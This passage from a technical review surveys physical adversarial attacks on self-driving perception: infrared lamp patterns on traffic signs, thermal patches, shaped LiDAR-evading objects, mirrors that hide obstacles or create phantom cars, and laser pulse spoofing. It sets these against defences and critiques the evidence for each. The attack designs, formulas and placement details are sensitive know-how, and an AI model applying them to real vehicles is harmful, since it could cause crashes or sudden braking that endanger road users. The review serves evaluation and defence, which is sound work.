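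This result is narrow because Shao chose shifts that kept every value within the limits, so a patch that uses the full brightness range could barely be shifted. The low-contrast patches are a more meaningful test, but Shao doesn't say how far they were shifted. A real lamp also changes each ink by a different amount, so its effect is less orderly than a uniform shift but more orderly than random drift. Shao photographed printed patches under warm indoor light and in daylight, but reports example predictions instead of success rates.

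In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested printed patches under a real coloured lamp, in a scene containing household objects and a picture of a person. One patch, placed beside the objects, was designed to stop YOLOv3 from detecting them. It stopped working when the lamp's hue was between about 200 and 300 degrees on the colour wheel, roughly blue to magenta. Without the patch, the detector performed consistently under all hues, so the lamp had weakened the attack rather than the detector.

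Shifting the image's hue digitally barely affected the patch. Schack and colleagues then trained a small neural network to find the combination of brightness, contrast, hue and saturation that best imitated the lamp. In one example, the detector's mean average precision was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the digital imitation, so the digital test made the patch look much stronger than it was. They trained the network on only 23 images, and a better one might narrow the gap, but adjusting an image's colours cannot recover spectral differences that the camera did not record.

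The brightness of the light had mixed effects. With a fixed exposure, the YOLOv3 patch lost its effect once the image became overexposed. A second type of patch, attached to the objects and designed for YOLOv5, often improved in brighter light. As the light increased from 4 to 61 lux, the detector's confidence in the person fell from 0.63 to 0.01. For the tennis racket the trend was the opposite, with confidence rising from 0 at 6 lux to 0.71 at 61 lux. (Lux measures the light that reaches a surface. Direct sunlight provides around 100,000.)

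Schack and colleagues' results come from one small indoor scene and two older detectors. They show that colour shifts can't be assumed harmless, but they don't establish how often a lamp would stop a patch on the road. In trials with real people, Bagley and colleagues also found that even their best patches remained sensitive to lighting. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) includes photographs of 30 kinds of patches at five light intensities, but varying intensity doesn't test the effect of changing the lamp's spectrum.

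Attackers can also exploit the victim's own headlights. *WIP* (2024), a work-in-progress report, proposes patches of retroreflective material, which sends light back towards its source. These patches are most effective at night, when the headlights illuminate them. An evaluator who tests only in daylight, or at night with a lamp beside the road, could miss this attack.

### Near-infrared light

People can see wavelengths up to about 760 nanometres, but typical camera sensors also respond to near-infrared light up to about 1,000 nanometres. Most consumer cameras have a filter that blocks this light. Without the filter, each colour channel also picks up near-infrared, which the camera records as red, purple or magenta. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) used this effect in *Invisible Reflections* to attack traffic-sign recognition with reflections of an infrared laser.

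In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) replaced the laser with an infrared lamp behind a transparent film printed with small squares. The sign looks unchanged to a person, but in the camera image the lamp gives most of it a reddish tint, while the areas shaded by the squares keep their normal colours.

The design needed a model of how infrared light changes an image. For each channel $c$, Zimmer and colleagues used

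$$I'_c = I_c + \rho_c I_{red}$$

where $I_c$ is the reading in ordinary light, $I_{red}$ the reading of the red channel, and $\rho_c$ a factor they measured at light levels from 100 to 6,000 lux. The factor shrinks as the surroundings get brighter, since the lamp's power is fixed. The formula assumes that a surface's red reading indicates how well it reflects infrared, which need not hold for every material. It was reasonably accurate for the signs they photographed, and slightly pessimistic. With real infrared photographs the attack always succeeded, compared with 88% to 94% for simulated ones.

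To find the positions of the squares, their software moved some of them at random and kept each change that brought the classifier closer to the wrong answer. It needed only the classifier's output scores, so this is a black-box attack on the model. For the physical tests, the software also averaged over these distortions:

- viewing angles of up to 35 degrees
- signs as small as 18 by 18 pixels
- rotations of up to 6 degrees
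- lightness changes of up to 20%
- misalignment of up to 5 pixels
- motion blur
- for detectors, different backgrounds

The physical tests used a Raspberry Pi camera without an infrared filter. The stationary tests used ten different patterns for each goal, so each pattern accounts for 10 percentage points of a rate. The rates for the moving car are percentages of video frames.

| Attacker's goal | Indoors | Outdoors | Car at 10 km/h | Car at 30 km/h |
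|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower one | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong sign | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The classifier still recognised the signs when the lamp shone on them without a pattern, so the infrared light alone doesn't explain these results. Nine of ten patterns worked on a second camera with a sensor from a different manufacturer. Car headlights made no significant difference, probably because regulations limit how much of their light reaches a sign at that height.

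Sunlight is a more serious obstacle. The stationary tests were run at about 1,000 lux, and the lamp's patterns were clearly visible only up to about 1,100 lux, the level of a heavily overcast day. In simulation, the success rate for making German speed limits look like the lowest one was 96% at 10 lux and 92% at 2,000 lux, but fell to 41% or less at 5,000 lux. Direct sunlight is about 20 times brighter than 5,000 lux. The results therefore support a threat at dusk, at night, in deep shade or indoors, but give no reason to expect the same lamp to work in full sun.

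#### Infrared-blocking filters

A filter that blocks infrared removes the pattern before the sensor records it. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with a different attack, in which a spinning bar of infrared LEDs creates a bright disc or a pair of sectors in front of a sign. They filmed it with two cameras that had the same sensor, only one of which had a filter. Two classifiers misread the sign in every image from the unfiltered camera but classified every image from the filtered one correctly, with an average confidence of about 93%. Because the sensors were identical, this is strong evidence that the filter was responsible.

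However, the filter has to block the wavelength the attacker uses. The LEDs emitted at 860 nanometres and the lamp used by Zimmer and colleagues at 808, so a filter that blocks only wavelengths above 830 would stop the LEDs but not the lamp. Filters also worsen a camera's night vision, and Zimmer and colleagues report that many car makers leave them out for this reason and to save money. The same researchers also tried putting infrared-absorbing films on the signs, but these made the signs considerably harder to recognise in ordinary light.

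An evaluator should therefore check whether the exact camera has a filter and which wavelengths it blocks. Some surveillance cameras move their filter aside at night, so the evaluator should test them in both modes. Near-infrared face recognition systems cannot use a blocking filter because they need infrared light to work. *Accessorize in the Dark* (Cohen and Sharif, 2023) describes physical attacks on such systems.

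Without a filter, the spinning LEDs worked against many models but not all. In stop-sign tests at 5 to 20 metres, the detector Faster R-CNN made no errors with the full disc and erred only at 20 metres with two sectors. When a car drove towards a speed-limit sign at up to 10 kilometres per hour, seven classifiers misread 23% to 98% of frames, depending on the model and the run. The attack also can't work in bright daylight, because the camera's exposure is too short to capture a full rotation of the bar.

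Software can detect some infrared attacks on cameras that have no infrared filter. Sato and colleagues' detector, which looks for the physical characteristics of laser reflections, catches 96% of their attacks. That method doesn't suit Zimmer and colleagues' attack, because their lamp doesn't produce the speckle typical of laser light. They instead count the separate shapes on a sign, because the projected squares add many. This reduced the attack's success rate to about 2% in stationary tests and 25% from a moving car, where distant signs were harder to divide into shapes. They chose the thresholds using the same images they tested on, which probably makes the defence look more effective than it is. An attacker could also try to fool the classifier with fewer shapes.

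Kühr and colleagues detect attacks by looking for the excess red and blue that infrared light produces around overexposed areas in their sensor's images. Their method found between 55% and 99% of attacks, depending on the test, with two false alarms in about 27,000 harmless images. It needs recalibration for each type of sensor. General defences were less effective against Zimmer and colleagues' attack, which still succeeded more than 60% of the time in digital tests against either image smoothing or adversarial training.

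### Thermal and multispectral cameras

Thermal cameras record much longer wavelengths, typically 8 to 14 micrometres, which objects emit because they are warm. Ink colours matter little here. The important properties are the temperature and the emissivity, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how well a surface emits thermal radiation. A surface with low emissivity mostly reflects the radiation of its surroundings. For an opaque surface, the total radiation that leaves it is approximately

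$$M = \varepsilon\sigma T^4 + (1-\varepsilon)\sigma T_{env}^4$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the emissivity, $\sigma$ a physical constant, $T$ the surface temperature and $T_{env}$ that of the surroundings, both in kelvin. Take cloth with an emissivity of 0.95 and metal foil with an emissivity of 0.1, both at 30 °C in surroundings at 10 °C. To a camera that assumes an emissivity of 1, the cloth appears to be at about 29 °C and the foil at about 12 °C.

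The pedestrian's printed board would look almost uniform to a thermal camera, because common inks and papers have similar emissivities. In the sun, dark areas may warm up more than light ones, but heat spreads sideways and blurs the differences. To create a thermal pattern, an attacker has to vary the temperature or the material. Zimmer and colleagues cite earlier attacks on thermal detectors that used small bulbs, special clothing and a wearable design called HotCold Block. For a digital comparison, they adapted HotCold Block to near-infrared images of traffic signs, where its shapes reached a success rate of 82.6%. This result doesn't show how well the design works against thermal cameras.

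Thermal patterns also change with time and weather. A warm pad cools down, and a surface that is colder than its surroundings at noon may be warmer than them at night. A test of a thermal attack should therefore record the temperatures of the object and its surroundings and how long the object had been outside, because a lux reading measures only visible light.

A single pattern for both visible and thermal cameras needs a feature that both can record. The simplest is shape, because a pad that differs from the clothing in both colour and temperature has the same outline in both images. The optimiser can search for an outline that lowers the combined loss of the two detectors, but it cannot use the fine colour variation available to an ordinary patch. Alternatively, the attacker can print one pattern for the visible camera and place warm or cold elements behind it for the thermal one. The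 two designs still affect each other, since ink over bare metal raises its emissivity and a thick printed layer blurs the heat pattern. An evaluator should count how often both detectors fail at the same moment.

Multispectral cameras divide light into more channels than the usual three, which leaves fewer metamers. A camera with a separate channel for each band in the earlier example would record ink A as (0.6, 0.2) and ink B as (0.4, 0.4), so it could distinguish them under either lamp. But extra channels give attackers more to manipulate, especially where people can't see the result. Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023) cover infrared and multispectral sensing in their survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, and point out that one person may pass both visible and near-infrared cameras. Shao, Schack and Zimmer all used cameras with three colour channels in their lamp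 and daylight tests, so we can't tell from their success rates whether additional channels would make a patch less effective.

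## LiDAR returns from shaped and mirrored objects

A LiDAR measures an object's shape only where its beams land. Neighbouring beams leave the sensor at slightly different angles, so the gap between them grows with distance. A flat square of width $w$ that faces the sensor from distance $d$ receives about

$$N \approx \frac{w^2}{d^2\tan\alpha_h\tan\alpha_v}$$

points per scan, where $\alpha_h$ and $\alpha_v$ are the horizontal and vertical angles between beams. The table works this out for a square 0.7 metres wide and beams 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically.

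| Distance | Gap across | Gap down | Points on the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 3.5 cm | 7 cm | about 200 |
| 20 m | 7 cm | 14 cm | about 50 |
| 30 m | 10.5 cm | 21 cm | about 22 |
| 50 m | 17.5 cm | 35 cm | about 8 |

At 50 metres the square is about four points wide and two high, too few to show its fine shape. At least one beam hits a bump 5 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high in about 70% of positions at 10 metres, but in only about 4% at 50 metres. An attacker who relies on such bumps can't know which ones the LiDAR will measure.

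### Errors in single returns

Each point also has an error along its beam. If the measured distances scatter with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, a single point can't reliably reveal a bump 3 centimetres high. Averaging 20 points on a flat area would reduce the error to less than half a centimetre, but at 50 metres only eight points land on the whole square.

Some points are missing because the echo from a dark or distant surface is too weak, or because a shiny surface reflects the light away from the sensor.

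A beam also has a width, so it can hit two surfaces at once. If it spreads by 2 milliradians, it is about 10 centimetres wide at 50 metres. If half of it hits the edge of a board and the other half hits a wall 10 metres further back, the receiver gets two echoes. Some LiDARs report both, while others report only one per pulse, often the strongest. If the second surface is only 30 centimetres behind the first, the echoes can merge and produce a point in the empty space between them.

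Most LiDARs report the position and intensity of each return. Intensity depends on the surface's reflectivity, distance and angle. Some detectors use intensity as an input, so two objects with the same shape but different materials can produce different detections.

### Optimising a shape through simulated beams

To design an adversarial object, an attacker typically describes its surface as a mesh, a set of corner points (vertices) joined into triangles. Software then simulates the LiDAR and adjusts the mesh:

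1. It sends out rays at the angles of the real LiDAR's beams and computes where each first hits a triangle.
2. It adds these hits to a recorded point cloud and removes the background points that the object would block.
3. It runs the detector on the result and computes a loss.
4. It moves the vertices a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process in other scenes and positions.

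Step 4 needs a gradient. For a ray from the sensor in direction $r$ and a triangle with a corner at $v$ and a perpendicular $n$, the distance to the hit is

$$t=\frac{n\cdot v}{n\cdot r}$$

If the corner moves slightly, $t$ changes smoothly, so the software can calculate which way to move the corner. The formula gives no gradient for a ray that just misses the object, although a small change in shape could make the ray hit it.

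A common loss comes from Tu, Ren and colleagues, in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*:

$$L = -\sum_{k} \text{IoU}_k\,\log(1-s_k) + \lambda\sum_i \Big\lVert v_i-\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)} v_j\Big\rVert^2$$

The first sum is over the boxes the detector proposes for the target. $\text{IoU}_k$ is the overlap between proposed box $k$ and the true box, from 0 to 1, and $s_k$ is the detector's confidence in box $k$. Boxes with high overlap and high confidence raise the loss most, so the optimiser acts on them first.

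The second sum is the smoothness penalty, which measures how far each vertex $v_i$ is from the average position of its neighbours $N(i)$. A vertex that sticks out by 10 centimetres adds four times as much to the penalty as one that sticks out by 5. This discourages spikes, which are hard to build and which sparse beams often miss. The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between attack strength and smoothness.

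### Early attacks, 2019 and 2020

*Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) presents LiDAR-Adv, a method for designing objects that a car's LiDAR system would fail to detect on the road. It targets version 2.0 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, which sorts LiDAR points into a grid and counts the points in each cell. Like rounding, this counting gives the optimiser no useful gradient, so LiDAR-Adv replaces it with a soft count that divides each point between neighbouring cells. For example, a point 30% of the way from one cell's centre to the next adds 0.7 to the first cell and 0.3 to the second.

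In simulation, objects 50 centimetres wide escaped detection in 32 of 45 combinations of position and orientation, while objects 75 centimetres wide escaped in 23. The larger objects may have been harder to hide because more beams hit them.

Cao and colleagues 3D-printed one object and drove a LiDAR-equipped car past it. Apollo missed the object in all 36 frames. It detected a plain box of the same size in 12 of 18 frames, missing it a third of the time. Successive frames of a drive are very similar, so 36 frames are much weaker evidence than 36 separate trials.

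In 2020, Tu and colleagues designed a single object to hide any small car from LiDAR detectors when placed on its roof. They added it digitally to KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, and counted a car as detected only if a predicted box overlapped the true one by more than 0.7. The attack success rate was 77% to 81% against two versions of the detector PIXOR, 58% against PointPillars and 32% against PointRCNN. Against PointRCNN, the rate was close to zero near the sensor, where the car itself reflects many points, and rose with distance.

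An object designed for PIXOR hid only 8% of cars from PointPillars, but one designed for PointPillars hid 55% from PIXOR. An unaltered couch on the roof hid 23% of cars from PIXOR, and shifting the couch's surface by at most 3 centimetres raised that to 69%.

Tu and colleagues did not build any of these objects. "Physically realizable" means that someone could make the shape, and their simulation assumes that a real LiDAR would measure it as designed. Shifts of 3 centimetres are about as large as common range errors, so the couch result especially needs a physical test.

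Retraining PIXOR with random shapes on car roofs reduced the attack's success rate from 77% to 14%, even when Tu and colleagues optimised a new object against the retrained detector. Accuracy on ordinary scenes did not fall. Adversarial training reduced the success rate to 11%.

### Rebuilding the object for sparse beams

Even a perfectly made object can produce points that differ from the design, because the optimiser encodes the attack in vertex positions while real beams mostly hit the faces between them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, identify surface irregularities as a source of sampling errors in designs like Tu and colleagues'. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues had tried to close this gap between the designed and measured points in *AE-Morpher* (2024).

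Suppose an adversarial vertex is the tip of a cone 10 centimetres deep and 10 centimetres wide at its base. A beam that lands 2 centimetres from the tip measures a distance 4 centimetres too long. On a flat plate facing the sensor, the same miss would hardly change the measured distance. Such misses are unavoidable for a moving car, because a beam that points one degree downwards lands 1.7 centimetres higher on the object after the car drives one metre closer.

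AE-Morpher leaves the original optimisation alone and rebuilds its result in four steps:

1. It simulates scans of the object from several distances, with small shifts at each. For every distance it picks the scan with the fewest points that still fools the detector, and keeps the vertices behind those points.
2. It stretches each of these vertices into a small upright face. In their tests Zhu and colleagues gave the faces no width, only height, because LiDAR points are denser horizontally than vertically.
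3. It joins neighbouring faces into a folded strip, gives the strip some thickness and stacks the strips in layers.
4. It adjusts the height of the layers. Taller layers catch more beams but are easier for people to notice.

(To support the second step, Zhu and colleagues cite gaps of 17 centimetres across and 49 down at a distance of 5.95 metres. Beams 0.2 and 0.4 degrees apart would be only 2 and 4 centimetres apart there. The vertical gap is the larger one in both cases, so the choice still makes sense.)

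They first tested 200 objects that had all hidden a car at 15 metres in the original digital test. The table shows how many still hid it when a simulated LiDAR scanned them.

| Distance | PointPillars, original | PointPillars, rebuilt | PointRCNN, original | PointRCNN, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 46.5% | 51.5% | 38.5% | 41.0% |
| 14 m | 45.5% | 65.0% | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| 15 m | 46.0% | 84.0% | 58.0% | 80.0% |
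| 16 m | 34.5% | 41.0% | 44.5% | 50.5% |

The scan alone caused about half of the original objects to fail at the distance they were designed for. Rebuilding them recovered much of the loss at 15 metres, but most of that gain disappeared at 16 metres.

Five of the 200 objects did better in a simulated approach from 20 metres to 2 metres, though these five may have been stronger than average. The original versions hid the car in 65% to 73% of frames. The rebuilt versions hid it in 82% to 91%, even though they were about a third as large when seen from behind.

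Zhu and colleagues cut the rebuilt objects from cardboard for less than $15 and scanned them with a 16-beam LiDAR. PointPillars missed a Toyota with the object on its roof in 71.4% of frames at night, as the LiDAR approached from about 12 metres. In daylight, it missed a different car with an object on its boot lid in 80.8% of frames between 12 and 3 metres. It detected the car consistently with plain cardboard on the roof, so the object's shape mattered.

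However, they never built an original object for comparison, so the physical results show only that a rebuilt object can work. The evidence that rebuilding helps comes only from simulation. The cause of the higher daytime rate is also unclear, because the car, the object's position and the layer height (18 centimetres instead of 14) all changed together.

The number of beam rows matters here. If the rows are 2 degrees apart, they are 42 centimetres apart at 12 metres, so a layer of 14 or 18 centimetres can fall between two of them. An evaluator should repeat the test with the LiDAR the vehicle will use.

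Zhu and colleagues also tried two defences. Smoothing the point cloud reduced the share of working objects from 84% to 22.5%, but also lowered the detector's average precision from 87 to 81 for cars and from 82 to 63 for cyclists. Adding a second LiDAR with its own detector lowered the attack's success rate by at most about 10 percentage points.

### Reproducing the results

Few of these studies share code, and they use different sensors, detectors and metrics. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an open framework that runs different attacks under the same conditions and measures success as the relative loss of average precision.

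When Cheng and colleagues ran Tu and colleagues' method in this framework, PointPillars lost 12% of its average precision for boxes seen from above, and PointRCNN lost 16%. The original paper had reported success rates of 58% and 32%. These are different measures, so the numbers aren't directly comparable and don't prove that the older result fails to reproduce. The choice of measure also matters within the framework. One of Cheng and colleagues' own objects reduced PointPillars' average precision by 24% for boxes seen from above and by 44% for full 3D boxes.

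A plain sphere placed on the roof as a control degraded the PV-RCNN detector more than the object from Tu and colleagues' method did. Cheng and colleagues also tested PointPillars in a driving simulator, with and without random noise added to the LiDAR data. The average precisions below are for the simulated car following another car.

| On the roof of the car ahead | Without noise | With noise |
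|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Plain sphere | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Tu and colleagues' method | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Cheng and colleagues' best object | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The attack still worked when noise was added. The noise made the plain sphere much more harmful, but the optimised object remained more harmful than the sphere. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, presumably in metres. That is far more than the few centimetres expected of a good LiDAR, so the second column describes an unusually poor sensor.

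Size also seems to matter more than detail when an object has to fool a detector it wasn't designed for. A larger area seen from above consistently made objects more effective in these cases, while smoothness and volume had no consistent effect. This fits the sampling calculation, because sparse beams capture a large outline better than they capture small bumps.

There is little evidence that these attacks transfer from simulation to reality. Cheng and colleagues 3D-printed a simulated object, put it on a small car and demonstrated the effect on a real LiDAR system, but did not report a success rate. They left physical tests out of their standard protocol because of the cost and the lack of common set-ups.

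Nearly all of this work also neglects reflectivity. Cheng and colleagues set it to zero for every point to study shape alone, since its values differ greatly between LiDAR models. Tu and colleagues used detectors that ignore it. If a vehicle's detector uses reflectivity, an object made of cardboard, painted metal or printed plastic could work better or worse than these results suggest. An evaluator therefore has to test the actual material as well as the shape.

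### Missing ground and mirror images

Shaped objects must work despite sparse and noisy returns. Shiny surfaces cause errors in the returns, which an attacker can use directly.

Most surfaces are rough and scatter light in all directions, so some of it returns to the LiDAR. A mirror-like surface reflects nearly all the light in one direction. In Shadow Hack (2025), shiny sheets on the road deflect the beams, so the ground points there disappear. The gap resembles the shadow behind a real object, and the detector reports an object that isn't there, as Nagata, Koide and colleagues summarise in *MirrorDrift* (2026). The sheets can be aluminium mats, according to Yahia, Alla and colleagues in *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025).

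Simple geometry limits such an attack. If the LiDAR is at height $H$, an object of height $h$ at distance $d$ hides a strip of ground of length

$$\ell=\frac{dh}{H-h}$$

behind it. For a LiDAR 2 metres above the road and an object 10 metres away, the strip is 3.3 metres long if the object is half a metre tall and 30 metres if it is 1.5 metres tall. Imitating the complete shadow of a car would take a very long mat, although part of a shadow may be enough to fool a detector. The right length also changes as the vehicle approaches.

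Mirrors can do more than remove points. If a beam hits a mirror, continues to another object and returns along the same path, the LiDAR assumes that the path was straight. It reports the distance

$$d_{measured}=d_{LM}+d_{MS}$$

$d_{LM}$ is the distance from the sensor to the mirror, and $d_{MS}$ is the distance from the mirror to the object. If the mirror is 5 metres from the sensor and the object is 4 metres from the mirror, a phantom appears 9 metres from the sensor in the direction of the mirror.

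Yahia and colleagues used fixed mirrors to hide real objects and add false ones. To hide an object, they placed a 60 by 40 centimetre mirror in front of a traffic cone 4 metres from a stationary car. The cone disappeared from the point cloud at all four mirror angles tested, from 0 to 45 degrees, and the driving software marked its position as free space. An ordinary board would also have hidden the cone, but the LiDAR would have detected the board itself as an obstacle.

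The mirror must block every beam that would otherwise reach the obstacle. A mirror halfway between the LiDAR and the obstacle needs to be at least half as wide and half as tall as the obstacle. A cone is easy to hide this way, but a car is much harder, especially since the blocked area shifts as the vehicle moves.

To make a car's LiDAR detect an object that wasn't there, researchers put mirror tiles, each 30 by 30 centimetres, at the corner of a junction. As the test car turned, the tiles reflected the car's own side back to its LiDAR. The car ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, with the CenterPoint detector. With two tiles, the detector reported an unknown object. With four, it reported a car with 65% confidence, and with six, a car with 74% confidence. When Autoware drove the car towards six tiles at 8 kilometres per hour, the phantom object made it stop.

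The mirror's angle determined when this happened. At 30 degrees to the LiDAR's forward axis, the phantom appeared only within a few metres, and the car braked abruptly in the middle of the turn. At 60 degrees it appeared before the turn. Yahia and colleagues fitted the number of phantom points with

$$N = 2500\,A^{1.25}\cos^{3.5}\theta\;e^{-(d-3)^2/4.5}$$

where $A$ is the mirror's area in square metres, $\theta$ its angle and $d$ its distance in metres. For 0.36 square metres at 30 degrees, this gives about 420 points at 3 metres and 57 at 6 metres. Turning the mirror to 60 degrees leaves about 60 points at 3 metres. Doubling the area multiplies the number by 2.4, so the growth is more than proportional, although the paper's text calls it sub-linear.

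The formula is only a rough guide. For 0.6 square metres at 7 metres and 60 degrees, it gives about 3 points, while the paper's own simulation of this case used about 25. The simulated car braked for those 25 points, so even a sparse phantom can be dangerous.

### Moving mirrors and localisation

MirrorDrift, the attack by Nagata and colleagues, targets a vehicle's estimate of its own position rather than its detector. Many robots and vehicles estimate how far they have moved by matching each LiDAR scan to earlier ones, as part of simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). If many points in the scans move in a misleading way, the estimated position drifts.

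To cause this, an attacker swings a large mirror slowly from side to side next to the route. If the mirror turns by $\Delta\theta$ between two scans, a phantom point at distance $r$ moves by

$$2r\sin\Delta\theta$$

The mirror can't turn too fast, because the software rejects pairs of points that are too far apart. With a 1-metre limit, the mirror can turn at most 2.9 degrees per scan for a phantom point at 10 metres. Nagata and colleagues turned the mirror at 7 degrees per second in their simulations. At ten scans per second, that moves a phantom point at 10 metres by 24 centimetres between scans, well within a 1-metre limit.

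The researchers used a computer to optimise the mirror's position and angle for a known route, and tested three SLAM programs. Average position errors were 0.06 to 0.21 metres without a mirror, 0.43 to 0.55 metres with a randomly placed mirror, and 2.3 to 3.3 metres with the optimised placement. When the simulation removed the real points that the mirror blocked but added no phantom points, the errors stayed below 0.25 metres, so the phantom points caused nearly all of the drift.

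In an outdoor test, Nagata and colleagues drove an electric wheelchair carrying a modern car LiDAR past a mirror measuring 1.6 by 0.8 metres. The three SLAM programs had errors of 3.5, 4.8 and 6.0 metres. The LiDAR recognises its own pulses by a pattern, which protects against injected signals but not against a mirror, because the mirror reflects the LiDAR's own pulses. They suspect that the attack was stronger than in simulation because the sensor's finer beams meant that more of them hit the mirror from further away.

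Wind made the motorised mirror unstable, so the researchers moved it by hand. They didn't compare the moving mirror with a still one in the same place, so it isn't clear how much the movement contributes.

The attack is limited mainly by the mirror's distance from the route. In simulation the mirror was 1.5 metres from the route at the closest point, and beyond 3 metres the optimised placement lost most of its advantage over a random one. Precise aiming matters less, since the attack still beat random placement when the position was off by up to half a metre in each direction and the angle by up to 5 degrees. All three programs tested relied on LiDAR, and two also used a motion sensor. Nagata and colleagues recommend adding satellite positioning or a count of wheel turns, which would give the vehicle other evidence of where it is.

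### Removing the false points

*MirrorGuard*, a defence by Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), removes phantom points before they reach the detector or the map of free space. It first looks for large flat surfaces that could be mirrors, and then uses three physical properties of a reflection:

- The line from the LiDAR to a phantom point passes through the mirror's surface.
- The mirror is opaque, so the LiDAR can't have measured a real object behind it along that line.
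- The light hits the mirror twice, which dims the echo. A mirror that reflects 90% of the light each time leaves 81% of it.

Dark asphalt and shadowed surfaces also look dim, so MirrorGuard uses brightness only as a confirming check on structures that seem to lie behind a suspected mirror, and it removes them only after several scans.

On nine real recordings of Yahia and colleagues' phantom attack, the defence removed 96.3% of the phantom vehicle's points. Of all the points it removed, 98.3% were phantom points, and it left 99.99% of the other points alone. It took 59 milliseconds per scan on an ordinary processor, which is fast enough for a LiDAR that scans ten times per second. In a driving simulator, a car without the defence stopped for the phantom in every run, while a car with it never did.

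This is strong evidence that MirrorGuard works against one specific attack. However, Alla and Yahia worked on both the attack and the defence, and the recordings come from a car park and a nearby road on one campus. MirrorGuard could perform worse on streets with many glass fronts. For the defence to work, the mirror must also be brighter than its surroundings and large enough to look flat, and the phantom must stay in view for several scans at a limited distance behind it. Bouferroum and colleagues exclude hidden objects, moving mirrors, curved mirrors and bad weather, so MirrorGuard does not address the hidden traffic cone or MirrorDrift.

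Zhang and colleagues defend instead against objects that hide a car by adding points around it. Their defence also sits between the LiDAR and the detector. A generative model, which has learned to produce realistic data, finds and removes points in suspicious regions that seem to come from adversarial objects. It needs no advance knowledge of the objects' number, shape or position. Zhang and colleagues report high detection rates with little delay in both simulated and real tests, whereas an earlier defence that searched for such points took several seconds per scan. They also report that the smoothing Zhu and colleagues tried fails when the attacker uses ordinary objects, such as billboards, instead of a specially shaped one.

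Both defences delete points. That can remove a phantom or uncover a car whose own points are still in the scan, but it can't restore points that the LiDAR never received. To deal with the cone behind the mirror, the vehicle needs to detect the mirror or view the scene with another sensor. Yahia and colleagues tried a thermal camera, which showed the mirror as a cool rectangle against the warmer road. That contrast can disappear in hot weather, and a thermal camera's resolution may be too low to show a small or distant mirror.

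## Injected laser pulses and LiDAR interference protection

An attacker can use a mirror to return a LiDAR's own light by a longer path, or use a laser to send light that the LiDAR never emitted. An ordinary laser pulse carries no mark of its origin, so the receiver registers only how much light of the right wavelength arrives and when. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, point out that any light arriving while the receiver is active therefore looks like a legitimate echo.

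The Velodyne VLP-16, an older LiDAR used in most early studies, accepts echoes for about 667 nanoseconds after each pulse, long enough for light to return from an object 100 metres away. A pulse from another source that arrives in that window can create a false point, and its arrival time determines how far away the point appears.

In the simplest attack, a device records the LiDAR's pulse and sends a copy back. If the device is 20 metres away, the pulse takes 67 nanoseconds to reach it and the copy takes another 67 to return, so the false point appears at least 20 metres away. Delaying the copy moves the point further out. To place a false point closer than the device, the attacker has to predict when the LiDAR will fire and send a pulse before the LiDAR's own pulse reaches the device.

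### Why a pattern needs exact timing

An injected pulse can change only the distance of a point, because the LiDAR assigns the point to the direction it is measuring at that moment. To fake the back of a car, an attacker has to know, for every point, which direction the LiDAR is measuring and when it fires to within a few nanoseconds.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, describe the resulting position as

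$$x' = x + (\delta_{point} + \delta_{scan} + \delta_{rand})\,u$$

where $x$ is the intended position and $u$ is a vector of length one that points from the LiDAR towards $x$. The error $\delta_{point}$ differs from point to point and roughens the shape. The error $\delta_{scan}$ is the same for all points in a scan, so the whole pattern jumps back and forth between scans but keeps its shape. With their own equipment, Sato and colleagues measured about 10 centimetres for the first and 35 centimetres for the second. The third error, $\delta_{rand}$, comes from the LiDAR's own timing and is zero if the LiDAR fires predictably.

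### Adv-LiDAR and its assumption

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) were the first to combine injected pulses with an adversarial example, in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. They tried to make Baidu's Apollo software detect an obstacle about 5 metres ahead where there was none. Injecting simple patterns, such as a fake wall, never worked. Their equipment could affect a sector only 8 degrees wide, too narrow to cover the whole back of a nearby car.

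They therefore looked for small patterns that Apollo's neural network would mistake for an obstacle. This method, Adv-LiDAR, models how injected points change the network's input and optimises the pattern using full knowledge of the network. Optimisation alone succeeded in only 30% of cases because it often got stuck at a pattern that no small change could improve. Adding a broad search over starting patterns raised the rate to about 75%.

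In Apollo's simulator, using recorded driving data, such patterns made a moving car brake suddenly and kept a car waiting at a junction when it should have driven on. The patterns were not tested on a real vehicle. The method assumes that the attacker can place the chosen points, which Cao and colleagues justified by the VLP-16's consistent firing sequence. They expected the attack to extend to a higher-resolution LiDAR of similar design.

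### Unpredictable timing and recognisable pulses

Newer LiDARs often break that assumption by varying the moment they fire, which is called timing randomisation. Manufacturers introduced it to keep LiDARs from disturbing each other, a problem that radars have too. If the firing time varies over an interval $T$, an injected point can land anywhere along a stretch of length

$$\ell = \frac{cT}{2}$$

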